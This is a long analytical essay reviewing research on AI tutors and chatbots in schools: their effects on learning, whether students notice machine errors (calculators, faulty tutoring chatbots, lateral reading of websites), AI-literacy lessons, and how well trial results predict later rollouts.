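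Master's students who didn't know which group anyone was in marked the advice from 1 to 5, and a language model scored its reasoning. ChatGPT raised the marks by 0.86 points, from an average of about 2.1, but the training did not raise them.

| Effect on students' advice | ChatGPT alone | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 5 | +0.86 points | None, or slightly negative |
| Clear chain of cause and effect | About +0.45 SD | About +0.15 SD |
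| Explaining why an idea should work | No clear effect | About +0.55 SD |
| Saying when an idea would fail | No clear effect | About +0.85 SD |
| Differing from other students' ideas | No clear effect | Higher |

The markers tended to give lower marks to advice that explained its mechanisms or admitted how it could fail, because only promotion and sales tactics earned credit under the marking scheme. This shows directly that a change in reasoning can go undetected in marks. A school that looked only at the marks would have concluded that ChatGPT worked and the training was useless.

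OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a substantial role in the study. Two of the paper's twelve authors work there, a third contributed while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. Bocconi University describes the study as a collaboration with the company. Registering the plan in advance and using blind marking limit the scope for bias in the results, but not in how the company presents them. In *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company writes that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". Asirvatham and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that they can't say whether students learned anything from ChatGPT or just obtained the text from it.

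Among students in the experiment who had no access to ChatGPT, a few minutes of training changed how they argued about a topic the training hadn't mentioned. However, the instructions reminded trained students to use the skills from the game, and the scoring measured those same skills. The students might not have used these skills a month later, or without the reminder.

The study shows much less about what ChatGPT does to thinking. Nobody retested the students without ChatGPT, so the 0.86 points are an effect on work done with the technology, not on what students can do without it. Trained students who had ChatGPT still explained their mechanisms and said when their ideas might fail. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using a skill when they could delegate the work. It may be, but a trained student could also have typed "add a sentence on when this wouldn't work"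 and pasted in the result. Even that takes some judgement about what a good argument needs, though less than writing the sentence.

Another weakness is that each group had only three or four classes. If differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in scores, and classes average about 81 students, the 1,053 students provide as much information as 1,053 ÷ (1 + 80 × 0.05), or about 210, assigned individually. The increase in marks from ChatGPT is large enough to be clear even with that few students. The finding that adding training to ChatGPT raised marks no further is much less certain.

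The trial's registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), also lists AI aversion and automation bias among its secondary outcomes. AI aversion roughly means rejecting a machine's good suggestions, and automation bias means accepting its bad ones. Teaching students to work out when a claim would be false might plausibly reduce automation bias without increasing AI aversion, but the main text of the paper gives no results for either.

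## Whether students learn to check what a machine tells them

Automation bias is older than chatbots, and one of the clearest demonstrations of it used a calculator. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave undergraduates at two American universities an on-screen calculator programmed to get some answers wrong. The students were told only that they were helping to try out a tutoring program.

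### The grandmother aged 114

In the first of three experiments, the calculator added 15% to two of six answers, so a student who typed 1994 − 1942 saw 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or entered the right answer despite what the screen showed. Among students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 21% did one or the other, compared with 7% for 6,766 ÷ 12, where the mistake is harder to see. When the program invited comments at the end, four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned that they had suspected it.

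In the second experiment, the researchers made the errors much larger by adding 120% to the correct answer. Half of the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers. The other half had to work out how old their grandmother was in 1994 if she was born in 1942, and the calculator gave 114. This time 61% of those who used the calculator for the subtraction showed suspicion, but still only 15% of those who used it for the division. Among its users, 42% showed no sign of doubt when it gave −63 for −9 × −7, and 74% showed none when it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9.

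In all three experiments, students with better numeracy were more likely to become suspicious, though they were as likely as other students to use the calculator. Wording the questions around real situations helped in the second and third experiments but not in the first, where the calculator gave a grandmother's age as a believable 60. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, larger errors made no significant difference by themselves but did matter when the questions also had real-life wording, presumably because it is easier to see that 114 is wrong when it is somebody's age.

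The third experiment tested whether students missed the calculator's wrong answers because they weren't trying. Those who scored in the top 15% had a chance to win a $5 gift card. They did better on the numeracy questions than students in the earlier experiments, but they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator. The prize was small, and students weren't randomly assigned to be offered it, so a larger reward might still make students more vigilant. The result does suggest that students can work hard and still not notice a wrong answer.

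These students' trust was reasonable, because ordinary calculators are very accurate. A student who trusts a chatbot as much will believe more false things.

### Two decades of checking websites

Schools have already tried to teach students to doubt what they read online, because the web, like AI tutors, mixes good information with bad. For years, many relied on checklists. The best known is the CRAAP test, which has students judge a page by its currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A student who follows it studies the page closely, but the page's owner controls nearly everything she sees there.

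An essay in Education Week gives the example of ILSI, a nonprofit that works on food science. No matter how carefully a student read its website, she would not learn that the confectionery company Mars left the group because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021. She could learn both facts by searching elsewhere.

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to see what other people said about the organisation behind it, a practice the researchers call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in much less time. Historians evaluate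 sources for a living, so their poor results suggest that general expertise does not make up for lacking this habit.

Few students habitually check what they see online. Joel Breakstone and colleagues gave 3,446 American high school students a set of tasks to complete with live internet access. One task used a video that claimed to show ballot-stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage was from Russia, as a quick search would have revealed, but 52% of the students called it strong evidence of voter fraud and only three traced its source. According to the News Literacy Project's *Study: Students show 'troubling' lack of news literacy skills*, little had changed since the same group's tests in 2016. In that earlier round, described in the American Federation of Teachers' magazine (2017), the researchers collected 7,804 responses from students in middle school through university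 and found consistently weak reasoning at every level.

Most of these students had used the web for much of their lives. Years of using a source of information do not, by themselves, teach people to check it, and this is probably the most useful lesson forecasters can draw about AI from the web's arrival in schools.

Explicit lessons worked better. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers of government classes in an urban school district to give six one-hour lessons over three months, then compared their students with students in similar classes without the lessons. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes the lessons, reports in its account of the study that the students who took them became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. The same researchers designed the lessons and the tasks, so the test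 probably favoured the method they taught, much as local tests favoured tutoring software.

Other teams and age groups have had similar results. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that university students learned the strategy in an online course with no live teaching. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, covers 2,278 middle and high school students, but only 316 were in classes that the researchers could match with a comparison class taught by the same teacher. Fewer than half of the 2,278 took the delayed test of whether the habit lasted, so its results are hard to generalise to the whole group. Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers* summarises another study, in which younger students opened new tabs more often after the lessons but also kept using their old,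 unreliable methods.

This is fairly good evidence that a few hours of teaching can get students to check websites, at least while the lessons are recent. It is weaker evidence that they will still do so as adults. Schools also took a long time to find the right lesson, which fits Reich's complaint about two decades of failed methods, since the better method came from watching people who were good at checking websites.

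### When the tutor gets it wrong

Checking an AI tutor is harder because students encounter its mistakes while they are still learning the subject. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a statistics chatbot that made planned factual errors. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, who included college students and older learners, could consult an online textbook and a search engine at any time. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

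On average, participants had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The study was not fully randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Some participants may also have noticed errors without reporting them, though the practice scores suggest that most believed what they read.

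Many participants checked an answer only if it clashed with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice a clash. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests introducing such chatbots only after a class has learned the basics of a concept.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 maths problems and randomly assigned them to get no feedback or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. The more errors learners received, the less accurate they judged the feedback to be, and those who already knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who had none. They also took longer and were more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues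 think they learned by working out what was wrong.

The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. This does not establish that an unreliable tutor is worse than one bad enough for learners to notice, because one group's gain can be statistically significant and another's not when the true difference between them is small. The learners also answered the same questions before and after, which makes improvement easier.

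Students sometimes trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 quiz conversations with ChatGPT. In 46 of them, a student ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, while in 14 a student got the answer wrong by following an incorrect suggestion. The paper concludes that students did not over-rely on AI, but these counts depend on how often ChatGPT was right. Suppose it gave a correct suggestion in 280 conversations and an incorrect one in 35. Students would then have wrongly rejected 46 of the 280 correct suggestions (16%) and wrongly followed 14 of the 35 incorrect ones (40%). A mostly accurate chatbot gives students few chances to follow bad advice, so the count of those mistakes would be low even if students made them at nearly every chance.

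Changing how the chatbot writes may help a little. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which shorter answers made errors of logic easier to spot, but learners didn't consult other sources more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. That seems unsurprising, because a warning on every answer doesn't help learners tell which answers to check.

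### Lessons in doubting AI

Several researchers have tried to teach students about AI's faults directly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The longer text took about four minutes to read. Everyone then got eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. The puzzles came from a competition for students about four years younger, so most participants knew enough maths to find the mistakes.

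| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Share of correct accepted minus share of incorrect accepted | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The students who read about ChatGPT's faults accepted fewer of its solutions, both correct and incorrect, but only the fall for correct solutions was statistically significant. They also scored worse on the measure of well-governed trust in the bottom row, though with so few students that difference could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on bad AI advice, although those tested other AI systems and older participants. But a warning that the machine makes mistakes gives students a reason to trust all its answers less without helping them find the mistakes.

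In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop in France. Those who attended learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They then practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and deciding whether to ask again.

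Two days later, all the students did six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Students from the workshop used 52% of these poor prompts unchanged, compared with 67% for the comparison group. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their opinions of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt was good enough to get a decent answer. Their final written answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, about one mark higher than the comparison group's.

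This looks much better than the Estonian result, but the study was weaker in some ways. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test, so those who took it may have been keener. Students also had the chatbot available when they wrote their final answers, so the extra mark doesn't show that they would do better without it. Still, asking twice as many follow-up questions is a large change in behaviour, and the students had not practised on these science problems.

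Both studies cast doubt on questionnaires as a measure of the skill. The Estonian students who read the longer text said they had learned how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they did no better at it. In France, students' reported views of AI and reported awareness of their own thinking did not predict their behavior or performance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes similar overconfidence among adults who used ChatGPT on logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. They scored higher with its help, but not by as much as they believed. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

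### One answer and no visible source

A web search returns a list of pages, so the user has to choose among them and can compare what they say. A chatbot usually does the choosing and comparing itself. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from each in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), people who learned about a topic from an AI summary developed shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search, even when both groups had seen the same core facts.

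The participants then wrote advice for someone else on the topic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants were paid the same regardless of how good their advice was, and that a student who needed the knowledge might dig further. The experiments measured how much people learned, not whether they could catch an error, but someone with shallow knowledge of a topic has less to check the next answer against.

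Outside experiments, people can use both chatbots and search engines. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that people who took up AI chatbots went on to visit a broader range of websites and increasingly combined chatbots with ordinary search. This suggests that people don't always stop at a chatbot's answer. But they may not have used the other sites to check what the chatbot wrote, and people who adopt a new tool may be more curious than average.

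Lateral reading only partly applies to chatbot answers. The Canadian lessons taught students to investigate a source, check a claim and trace information to where it first appeared. An answer without links gives students no source to investigate, and the reputation of the company behind the chatbot is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is true. If the answer includes links, students can trace it, but they must judge each linked site and confirm that it supports the claim the chatbot attributed to it.

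Checking a claim elsewhere still works for facts that other people have published. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, a student can find the right one in a minute, as long as her source didn't get it from a chatbot.

Lateral reading, or checking a claim against other websites, hardly works for much of what an AI tutor tells a student, because the tutor is responding to her own work. At Carnegie Mellon, a chatbot wrongly hinted that a student's method counted some card hands more than once, when the method missed some instead. No website discusses that student's method. She could only have caught the mistake by listing a few hands and seeing which ones her method left out, and that required understanding the problem. Teaching lateral reading will therefore help students more when they ask a chatbot about the news than when they use a maths tutor.

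### Knowledge and trust can pull apart

An AI tutor could change students' ability to judge AI by teaching them the subject. Suppose a chatbot is given a word problem about a school play that took in $840, and it gives 75 as the number of adults who came. A student who has learned to check answers against the problem can calculate that 75 adults and 45 children would have paid $675 plus $225, or $900. She can find the error without consulting a source or having special training in AI.

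The evidence consistently suggests that knowing a subject helps people check a machine's answers. Numeracy helped people check the calculator, and prior knowledge helped them check the false maths feedback. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting an AI's good programming advice and rejecting its bad advice, with a correlation of 0.37. This supports Reich's second account, in which using AI well mostly requires knowing the subject.

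The effect would probably be small. Suppose a tutor raises students' knowledge by 0.2 SD, roughly what good tutoring software has achieved. Even if the correlation of 0.37 is entirely causal, their judgement of AI answers in that subject would improve by only 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07 SD. With the Tennessee trial's gain of 0.06 SD a year, it would improve by about 0.02 SD a year. The real effect is probably smaller, because students who enjoyed hard thinking were also better judges, and such students tend to know more anyway. A tutor that taught the specific things a chatbot tends to get wrong could have a larger effect.

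Students also need to apply what they know. Most undergraduates can subtract 1942 from 1994, yet four out of five did not question an answer of 60. An AI tutor could also affect how much students trust such systems and how often they check them. If a tutor is right every day for years, a student has good reason to stop checking it. She may then trust a different chatbot just as much, or trust the same tutor in a subject where it is less reliable.

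Li's study of the faulty statistics chatbot offers some support for this worry, since participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. But participants with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, which is evidence against it. Perhaps people who often use ordinary chatbots have been misled by them and learned to be careful. If so, the effect of a school's AI tutor on students' trust will depend on whether they ever notice it making a mistake.

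### When mistakes become rare

AI tutors' error rates vary. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a practice statistics exam contained errors, even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers. Some were one-word slips or bad translations, but others were misleading explanations whose errors a student would struggle to notice. In the British trial where human tutors checked LearnLM's messages, about one in a thousand contained an error. No More Marking, an assessment company, estimates that a student who used such a tutor in every maths lesson might see 12 errors a year.

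A student who encounters twelve errors a year, at a rate of one per thousand messages, reads 12,000 messages. At half a minute each, checking them all would take 100 hours, or more than eight hours for each error found. At an error rate of 7%, she would find one about every seven minutes. A sensible person checks much less when the error rate is the lower one. If she noticed only 15% of the twelve errors, as in the statistics experiment, she would catch about two a year, which is hardly enough practice to build a habit.

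A more accurate AI tutor can leave students better off even if they never check it. Per thousand messages, a student who catches half of the errors from the tutor that is wrong 7% of the time still believes 35 falsehoods, while a student who never checks the more accurate tutor believes one. For maths homework, the second student is clearly better off, and she is right to trust her tutor.

A student who trusts an accurate tutor can run into trouble when she uses something less reliable. Calculators are about as accurate as a machine can be, and most students did not react when one made fairly small errors. Accurate tutors may likewise leave students with more true beliefs but less able to notice errors. Nobody has shown that this will happen with AI, and it need not if schools teach checking separately, as they eventually did for websites.

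One way to do that is to add errors on purpose. A tutor could show a student five worked solutions each week, tell her that some might be wrong, and ask her to find and explain the errors. She would then get regular practice even if the tutor became very accurate. The warning matters because participants who met unannounced errors in the statistics chatbot did much worse on the practice problems. Some of the exercises should contain no errors, or students will learn to reject everything, as some of the Estonians seem to have done.

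### After the AI has gone

None of these experiments taught students with an AI tutor for a term or more and then tested how well they judged AI answers. The longer tutoring trials in Tennessee and Sierra Leone reported maths scores instead. The closest thing to a later test comes from a month-long study of adults who used AI to check the news.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people in the United States and Britain judge whether pictures with headlines were real or fake, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged new items alone. Discussing items with the chatbot raised accuracy on those items by 21 percentage points. On the new items, accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the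 first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

The damage may have been less lasting than the headline figure suggests. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by 7 points over the month, a change that could be due to chance. If people had lost the skill, their accuracy should have fallen just as much at that point. Tiredness or a temporary drop in effort after using the chatbot would explain the pattern better. No group did the same sessions without AI, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

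MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* quotes Danry as saying that AI systems that "tell" encourage reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did tend to spot more fakes alone afterwards. But the researchers did not assign the questioning at random, and they examined about 20 such features of the conversations, so a few would probably look helpful by chance. This finding is a reason to test tutors that ask questions, which most AI tutors with guardrails are supposed to do.

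The study also tested how well participants judged news, not AI. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong, so participants never had cause to doubt it and reasonably agreed with it more as the weeks went by.

A school trial that already compares students with and without an AI tutor could fill much of this gap with one extra lesson. Both groups would judge a mix of right and wrong answers from an unfamiliar chatbot, half in maths and half in history. If the tutored students did better only in maths, the likely reason would be that they knew more maths. If they accepted more wrong answers in both subjects, they would have learned to trust machines too much, even if their maths scores had gone up.

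## How well school trials predict later rollouts

A trial shows what a technology did for the students who took part. A school system choosing an AI tutor wants to know what will happen to other students, who have different teachers and will probably get a newer version of the product. Researchers call this the problem of external validity.

### How well one study predicts the next

The economist Eva Vivalt collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of program in developing countries, including cash payments, deworming and microfinance (small loans to poor households), to estimate how well earlier results predict the next study of the same kind of program. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) reports that a forecaster who knew only the earlier results would typically be right 67% of the time about whether a similar study would find a benefit or a harm, compared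 with 50% for a coin toss. Forecasts of the effect's size typically missed by 2.15 times the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives slightly worse figures from the published version, with 61% for the direction and an error of about 249% for the size.

Some programs were much more predictable. Bed nets reduced malaria and conditional cash payments raised school enrolment so consistently that a forecaster could predict the direction of the effect at least 90% of the time. For most effects of microfinance, the forecaster would do only slightly better than a coin flip. Perhaps this is because a bed net works in much the same way wherever there are mosquitoes, while the effect of a loan depends on what the borrower does with it. The effect of an AI tutor similarly depends on how the student uses it.

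Rachel Glennerster, another economist, thinks generalising is much less of a problem and isn't convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?* The 67% applies to a forecaster who knows only what kind of program the new study tests, which is less than forecasters usually know. Vivalt (2020) found that differences in study characteristics explained an appreciable part of the disagreement between results.

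One of those characteristics was who ran the program. In Vivalt's 2019 analysis, effects were about 0.08 SD smaller when governments ran programs, even after she adjusted for the size of the study. Governments may have taken on harder cases, which may explain some of the difference. But a loss of 0.08 SD would cancel most of the gains that trials of classroom technology have found.

### The usual size of an effect in schools

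*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million students. England's Education Endowment Foundation and a branch of the US Department of Education commissioned the trials. Most tested reading or maths programs, and few were about technology. Both funders publish every result, so the sample doesn't leave out programs that failed.

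The average effect was 0.06 SD, and half of the trials found 0.03 SD or less. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that, with the average effect, a randomly chosen student who had the program would outscore a randomly chosen student from the comparison group 51.7% of the time. Still, 0.06 SD is not trivial, because Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite an estimate that American students' reading scores rise by about 0.23 SD between fifth and sixth grade. By that measure, the average program added roughly a quarter of a year's progress at that age.

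In the English trials, programs tested under ideal conditions had an average effect of 0.05 SD. Those tested in more ordinary conditions, with less involvement from their developers, averaged 0.01 SD. This looks like the shrinkage that supporters of the small-effects view expect, but the two averages come from different programs, not from the same programs tested under both conditions.

Some effects appear to shrink because the first result was too high. Collins quotes a comparison of "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. In studies published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took up an offer or service by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American units that run nudges for governments, the average increase was 1.4 points. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference, so most of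 the apparent drop was probably not a real loss of effectiveness.

Research on AI in education seems to have a similar problem. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in 39 reviews combining studies in this field, all of which had reached positive conclusions. A forecast that starts from the average in such a review will probably be too high.

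### Putting a range on the next result

Results differ because programs work better in some places than in others, and because every trial has some luck in it. A prediction interval allows for both:

average effect ± 1.96 × √(variance between studies + sampling variance)

The variance between studies measures how much the true effect differs from place to place. Vivalt argues that this is the quantity to use when judging whether a result will hold elsewhere. The sampling variance measures how much the new study's result could differ from the true effect by chance.

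Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 trials of a kind of software found an average gain of 0.10 SD, and that the true effect varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.08. A new trial with 800 students in each group would have a sampling error of about 0.05. The interval is then

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.0064 + 0.0025) = 0.10 ± 0.18,

or from a loss of 0.08 SD to a gain of 0.28 SD. A larger trial would hardly narrow it. Even with no sampling error at all, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26, because the remaining uncertainty is about the place. The 95% confidence interval for the *average* of those 25 trials would be only 0.06 to 0.14, and it is easy to mistake this for a forecast. It shows that the software works on average, while the next district could still see no benefit.

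The same method gives a rough forecast from the 141 real trials. Judging by the confidence interval around their average, their results had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which already includes both kinds of variance. The next large trial's result should therefore fall between −0.18 and 0.30 SD. The actual distribution is lopsided, with results ranging from a loss of 0.16 SD to a gain of 0.74 SD.

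A forecast should move towards a new result by a fraction equal to the variance between studies divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. For example, the trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone found an effect of 0.26 SD, with a sampling error of about 0.12 SD. Someone who had expected 0.06 SD, and who thought true effects varied by 0.08 SD, should move 0.08² ÷ (0.08² + 0.12²), or 31% of the way, to about 0.12 SD. If a larger trial had found the same effect with half the sampling error, they should move 64% of the way, to 0.19 SD.

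A supporter of the tutoring view could object to the starting point because the 141 trials took place in England and the United States, where the usual lessons may be harder to improve on than in Sierra Leone. Someone who thought true effects varied by 0.20 SD would move 74% of the way toward the trial's result and expect 0.21 SD. People who agree on a trial's results can therefore still disagree about what to expect next, because they disagree about which earlier cases resemble it.

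### Checking a forecast against Khanmigo

The gains in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo were within the range that earlier software trials would have predicted. According to *One Click Away*, field experiments with older maths software generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Khanmigo's gains were 0.06 SD a year over two years and 0.08 SD in the second year, both near the bottom of that range. For students who attended throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD.

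The forecast from the reference class was right here, but it was easy to get right. If the results of large education trials follow a bell curve with an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.12, about 40% of them would fall between 0.05 and 0.20 SD regardless of what they tested. The forecast would also have been wrong in the first year, when the effect was close to zero.

The result is more useful for ruling out another reference class, human tutoring. *One Click Away* puts the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3 SD. A forecast based on human tutors, which Khan's TED talk encouraged, would have been about four times the gain that appeared in Khanmigo's second year. Khanmigo cost roughly 15 dollars per student per year, compared with several thousand for intensive human tutoring.

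The low result is a little less disappointing because many of the comparison classes also used adaptive programs, such as Waggle. The trial therefore partly compared one kind of software with another, and a forecast based on comparisons with ordinary lessons should have been lower.

An ordinary rollout would probably achieve less than the trial did. Tennessee students practised for about 30 minutes a week because the sessions were compulsory. *One Click Away* cites an estimate that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. At the trial's rate of 0.007 SD per hour, three hours would produce a gain of 0.02 SD.

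### Forecasting what students can do alone

Calculator studies provide the longest record of how a classroom technology affects unassisted performance. Their average effects ranged from a loss of 0.02 SD to a gain of 0.14 SD. A forecast based on those averages would have been about right for GPT Tutor in Turkey but wrong for GPT Base, which lowered scores by about 0.2 SD. The loss that calculator studies found in fourth grade was closer to the GPT Base result, but few people would have picked it out in advance.

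Studies of AI itself are the other candidate. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in Stanford's November 2026 review, found 32 new papers that could show cause and effect, out of 868 that had joined their collection. That brought the total to 52, up from 20 in March, when Stanford SCALE found no such study of students in American schools. The November review has five:

- **Coursemojo**, an AI reading and writing program, has two studies covering 4,816 sixth graders. Students who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state exam in one study and 10.5 points higher on Texas's in the other. The students in the second study did no better on a separate national test. Neither study assigned students at random.
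- **NUMI** is the maths program that students near Chattanooga used for one class period.
- **ALEKS** supplied the decade of records on word problems and graph problems.
- **Learn Your Way**, which turns a textbook chapter into an interactive lesson, raised scores among 58 high school students, both immediately and three to seven days later.

The review covers papers published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the Khanmigo trial. Walker and colleagues conclude that the research still doesn't show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains.

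AI studies don't yet predict one another well. In Turkey, students whose chatbot gave hints did better on the exam than those whose chatbot gave answers. In a newer experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation from GPT-5 did better afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. AI that chose exercises for each student made no detectable difference in rural China, but in Taiwan it raised high school students' scores on an unassisted programming exam by 0.15 SD. Delaying access to a chatbot didn't help students in Germany. In Spain, students did better when software controlled whether and when the chatbot opened than when they could use it freely, but no better than students without a chatbot.

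A rough calculation shows that such results do little to predict the next one. Five results on work without AI are about −0.20 SD with GPT Base, about −0.02 SD with GPT Tutor, +0.34 SD for German students reading a textbook, −0.20 SD for adults doing fractions, and about −0.21 SD on the Carnegie Mellon midterm. Their average is −0.06 SD and their standard deviation is 0.24, which gives a prediction interval from −0.52 to 0.40 SD. With only five results, the proper interval is wider. That range includes losses large enough to alarm schools and gains larger than those from most human tutoring.

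Sorting the studies by what the AI did for students should narrow the range of results. Walker and colleagues find that AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but neither use consistently improves learning. They caution that differences between the tools, tasks and students could explain the pattern. If the studies are also sorted by subject and the students' age, hardly any group contains more than two.

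### No average for judging AI

The formula cannot yet be applied to students' ability to judge what an AI tells them, because no long trial of an AI tutor has measured that ability. A first trial would provide an average effect, but estimating how much the effect varies from place to place would require several more.

Experience with the web and the calculator suggests that students won't learn to check an AI tutor just by using one. But it doesn't support a numerical estimate or show whether years with an AI tutor would make students worse at checking than they would have been without one.

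Two small experiments in the Stanford review come close to testing independent reasoning. Among 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting an AI rated it as less credible than those who could use it freely. As with the Estonian students, a change in trust need not mean better judgement. In Taiwan, tenth graders who worked with ChatGPT's study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who had feedback from classmates or no extra help. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only 90 students across three groups, and the result doesn't show whether those using ChatGPT would have caught its mistakes.

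### What changed around Mindspark

When a program moves from a trial into ordinary schools, its software may be the only part that stays the same. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2016) describes a Delhi trial of Mindspark, a program that adapts maths and Hindi exercises to each student. Students used it after school, with a teaching assistant. *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) reports that it raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

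A school that puts Mindspark on its ordinary timetable loses the extra hours, and perhaps the assistant too. The school then gains only if students learn more from the software than from the lessons it replaces. Suppose the same number of hours of ordinary maths lessons would have raised scores by 0.20 SD. Replacing those lessons with Mindspark would produce a net gain of 0.37 − 0.20, or 0.17 SD, even if students learned as much from the software as before. Students who come to an after-school centre may also be keener than a whole class.

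Olsen and Thomas describe an experiment in Gujarat in which students learned less when a program replaced time with their teacher, and more when they used it outside school hours. Early AI results may also depend on whether the tool replaces teaching or adds to it. *One Click Away* cites a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which Rori, an AI maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 SD with two sessions a week. A ministry that wants that result needs to schedule the same sessions, in addition to providing the chatbot.

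### A moving product and a comparison group with AI

Older programs stayed the same while researchers tested them. *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* (Alicea and McCormick, 2026) points out that randomised trials assume a stable product, while developers constantly update AI models. A state could wait years for evidence about a version that no longer exists. Khanmigo, for example, changed during and after the Tennessee trial.

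The studies in the Stanford review used models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Results that depend on what students do should hold up longer than those that depend on a model's mistakes. GPT Base's frequent wrong answers can't be used to predict what a current model would do. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered a text better when they took notes than when they only discussed it with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. A newer model would explain the text better, but students who read its explanation would still skip putting the text into their own words.

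Alicea and McCormick want developers to run quick, cheap comparisons of design choices first and leave large trials until the product is stable. This makes sense for testing whether students answer a prompt or ignore it. It is riskier for independent reasoning, because a company can measure clicks within an hour but may not see the effects of lost practice until an exam months later.

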